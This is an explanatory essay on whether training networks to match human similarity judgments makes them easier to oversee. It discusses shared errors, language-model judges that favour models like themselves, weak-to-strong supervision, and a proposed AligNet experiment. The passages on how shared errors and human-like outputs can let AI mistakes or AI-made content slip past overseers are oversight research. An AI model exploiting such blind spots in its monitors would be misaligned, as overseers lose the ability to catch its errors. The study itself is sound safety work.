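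The illustration assumes that the person decides before seeing the model's answer and isn't swayed by it. It also doesn't show how many errors people and models share. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) measured this with distorted images and found that people shared errors with one another more than with almost any model. On that task, a second person would be more likely than most models to repeat an overseer's mistakes. Shared errors may be a modest problem for now, but training that makes networks more human-like could increase them.

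Training a network to match human similarity judgments won't necessarily make it share people's errors. A similarity judgment has no correct answer, so a network can learn to group photographs as people do without learning to mislabel the ones that people mislabel. Sucholutsky and colleagues point out that two systems can have similar representations but different outputs, or the reverse. Testing whether the training has this effect would require measuring the network's error consistency with people before and after it.

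### Evidence from models that judge other models

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) studies shared errors between language models. Developers increasingly use one model to grade another's answers or label its training data, and shared errors could weaken this kind of oversight too. The researchers modified the error consistency metric to distinguish between different wrong answers and to account for the probability a model assigns to each option.

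In the first experiment, nine models judged answers that other models had written to 8,707 difficult questions. The judges had to rely on their own knowledge, as a human overseer often must. They gave higher marks to models whose errors were more like their own, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because more accurate models deserve higher marks and also tend to be more similar to a capable judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

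A Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of those from a Llama model with 70 billion, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%). Judges also favored similar models from different families, so choosing a judge from another developer doesn't fully prevent this bias.

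This can happen even if the judge has no preference for models like itself. If it marks an answer correct whenever the answer matches its own belief, it will mark every shared error correct, as in the illustration with the person and the model. The same should apply to people who grade from their own knowledge, though Goel and colleagues tested only models. They compared outputs rather than representations, and their evidence is correlational. They note that nobody yet has a good way to make a model less similar to another without also making it less capable.

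In a comparison of 130 language models, more capable models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. If this trend continues, models will become less useful for checking each other, but people may have to rely on such checks more as models' errors become harder for them to find.

### Errors and origins that become harder to spot

A strange error, such as calling a dog in a blurred photograph a car, attracts more attention than one a person could easily have made. Sucholutsky and colleagues raise a related risk, that closer representational alignment could make it harder to detect that an AI system produced a text, video or conversation, but they don't cite an experiment. If they are right, similarity would remove a cue people use to decide when to be on guard.

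They also warn that developers have to decide which people a system should resemble, which can introduce biases. Suppose the software for scoring job candidates groups them exactly as the employer does, and both mistake a confident manner for skill at teamwork. The employer will find the software predictable and its recommendations sensible, and won't notice the candidates both have misjudged. A job seeker or an outside auditor with a different idea of teamwork would be more likely to object.

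Measuring the similarity between human and model representations can help an overseer even when increasing that similarity wouldn't. Sucholutsky and colleagues suggest that researchers could use such comparisons to find out why a system's outputs differ from people's. Mahner and colleagues did something like this when they found that a dimension in VGG-16 that seemed to be related to animals also responded to cages and mesh. An overseer who knew this could pay special attention to pictures of empty cages. Training the network to be more human-like might remove the fault or only make it harder to find.

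### Corrections that spread as intended

An overseer who corrects one answer usually wants the correction to apply to similar cases. Suppose a network that relies on backgrounds labels a husky in the snow as a wolf, and the overseer changes the label to "husky". If the network represents this photograph as close to those of other huskies, the correction should spread to them. If it represents the photograph as close to other snowy scenes, it may start to label wolves in the snow as huskies.

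Human-like similarities should make a network easier to oversee, because the overseer and the network would then treat the same cases as similar. The best evidence for this is indirect. In the experiments on learning values and on teaching, learners usually did better on new cases if they represented those cases as the source of the labels did.

A correction also has to contain something the model doesn't already know, so differences between the supervisor and the model help. Goel and colleagues tested this with weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker one's answers. Researchers use it as a stand-in for people supervising a model more capable than themselves. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the stronger model started at 75.1% accuracy and its supervisor at 79.2%, because the supervisor had already trained on the task. After weak-to-strong training, the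 stronger model reached 82.5%.

The stronger model gained more from the supervisor's training on tasks where its errors had been less like the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. The researchers also trained a copy of the stronger model on the correct answers. On test questions that this copy still got wrong and the supervisor got right, the model trained by the supervisor was right 42.2% of the time. It had evidently learned things from the supervisor that the copy had not learned from the correct answers.

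These findings are compatible with the case for similarity. The best overseer for correcting a model may have knowledge the model lacks, and so make different errors, but still group cases in a similar way. A representational score could help measure the similarity in grouping, while error consistency measures the overlap in errors. No experiment described here varies these two properties separately.

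Even perfect agreement with a model about which cases are alike won't help an overseer who has no chance to act. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues treat the ability to correct a system, which requires time, skill, tools and authority, as separate from having compatible representations. A driver whose car alerts them at the last second has too little time to respond, and a manager who only signs off on software's hiring recommendations has authority but isn't really using it. They add that a person's responsibility shouldn't exceed their authority, and their authority shouldn't exceed their ability.

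### An experiment that could settle the question

AligNet and its control, UnaligNet, are well suited to testing all three abilities because they differ only in that AligNet's training drew on human similarity judgments. A researcher could randomly assign overseers to one model or the other and compare how well they do. Because the models differ by design, the researcher wouldn't have to pick the most human-like network from a ranking, which Avitan and Golan found unreliable even with millions of triplets.

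The two versions would have to be equally accurate, or overseers might do better with AligNet simply because it made fewer errors. The researcher could add a classifier to each version and adjust its training until both labelled, say, 80% of a separate set of photographs correctly, overall and in each category. The photographs should be new to both networks. Before the experiment, each overseer would label some of them alone, which would show how many errors that person shared with the assigned network. The rest of the experiment would have three parts:

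1. **Predicting.** Overseers study examples of the network's labels and then predict its labels for new photographs, as in the experiment by Colin and colleagues. Half of the photographs are ones that the network gets wrong, so that giving the correct label isn't enough.
2. **Noticing errors.** Overseers see new photographs with the network's labels and flag those they think are wrong. Here errors occur at their natural rate of one in five, because people who expect few errors may overlook them. The researcher counts false alarms as well as errors found, since someone who flagged everything would miss nothing.
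3. **Correcting.** Overseers change a fixed number of labels and mark which other photographs each change should affect. The researcher retrains both classifiers in the same way, then counts the intended changes and the new errors.

The prediction part alone would need at least 70 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 65%, if each person made 21 predictions, as in the earlier experiment. The real number would be higher, because some people are better at the task than others. The researcher should also use several pairs of networks, such as the AligNet and control versions of ViT-B, DINOv2 and SigLIP, because an advantage found with a single pair might come from some peculiarity of those two networks.

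A measure of shared errors should account for how hard each photograph is. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) uses a version of error consistency that compares a model's result on each item with the share of ten observers who got it right. The researcher could calculate this for both networks, and use each overseer's own labels to check whether people miss more of a network's errors when they make the same errors themselves.

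If AligNet's overseers did better on all three parts, that would be strong evidence that human-like similarity helps with oversight, at least for labelling photographs. If they predicted better but noticed fewer errors, the value of similarity would depend on whether the job was to predict the network's behaviour or to catch its errors. If they did no better on any part, AligNet's higher scores would show only that it had learned to reproduce human similarity judgments. Because the networks are matched on accuracy, none of these results would show whether AligNet is safer for other reasons, such as making fewer errors on unusual photographs.

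No published study appears to have made this comparison. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe AligNet as a step towards more interpretable systems, but when they compared it with the control using human participants, the participants judged which images were alike and did not oversee either network. It is unclear whether any AI developer used a human-similarity score in a safety report published in 2026. A developer that did so would need an experiment like this one to show that the score is related to how easily people can oversee a model.
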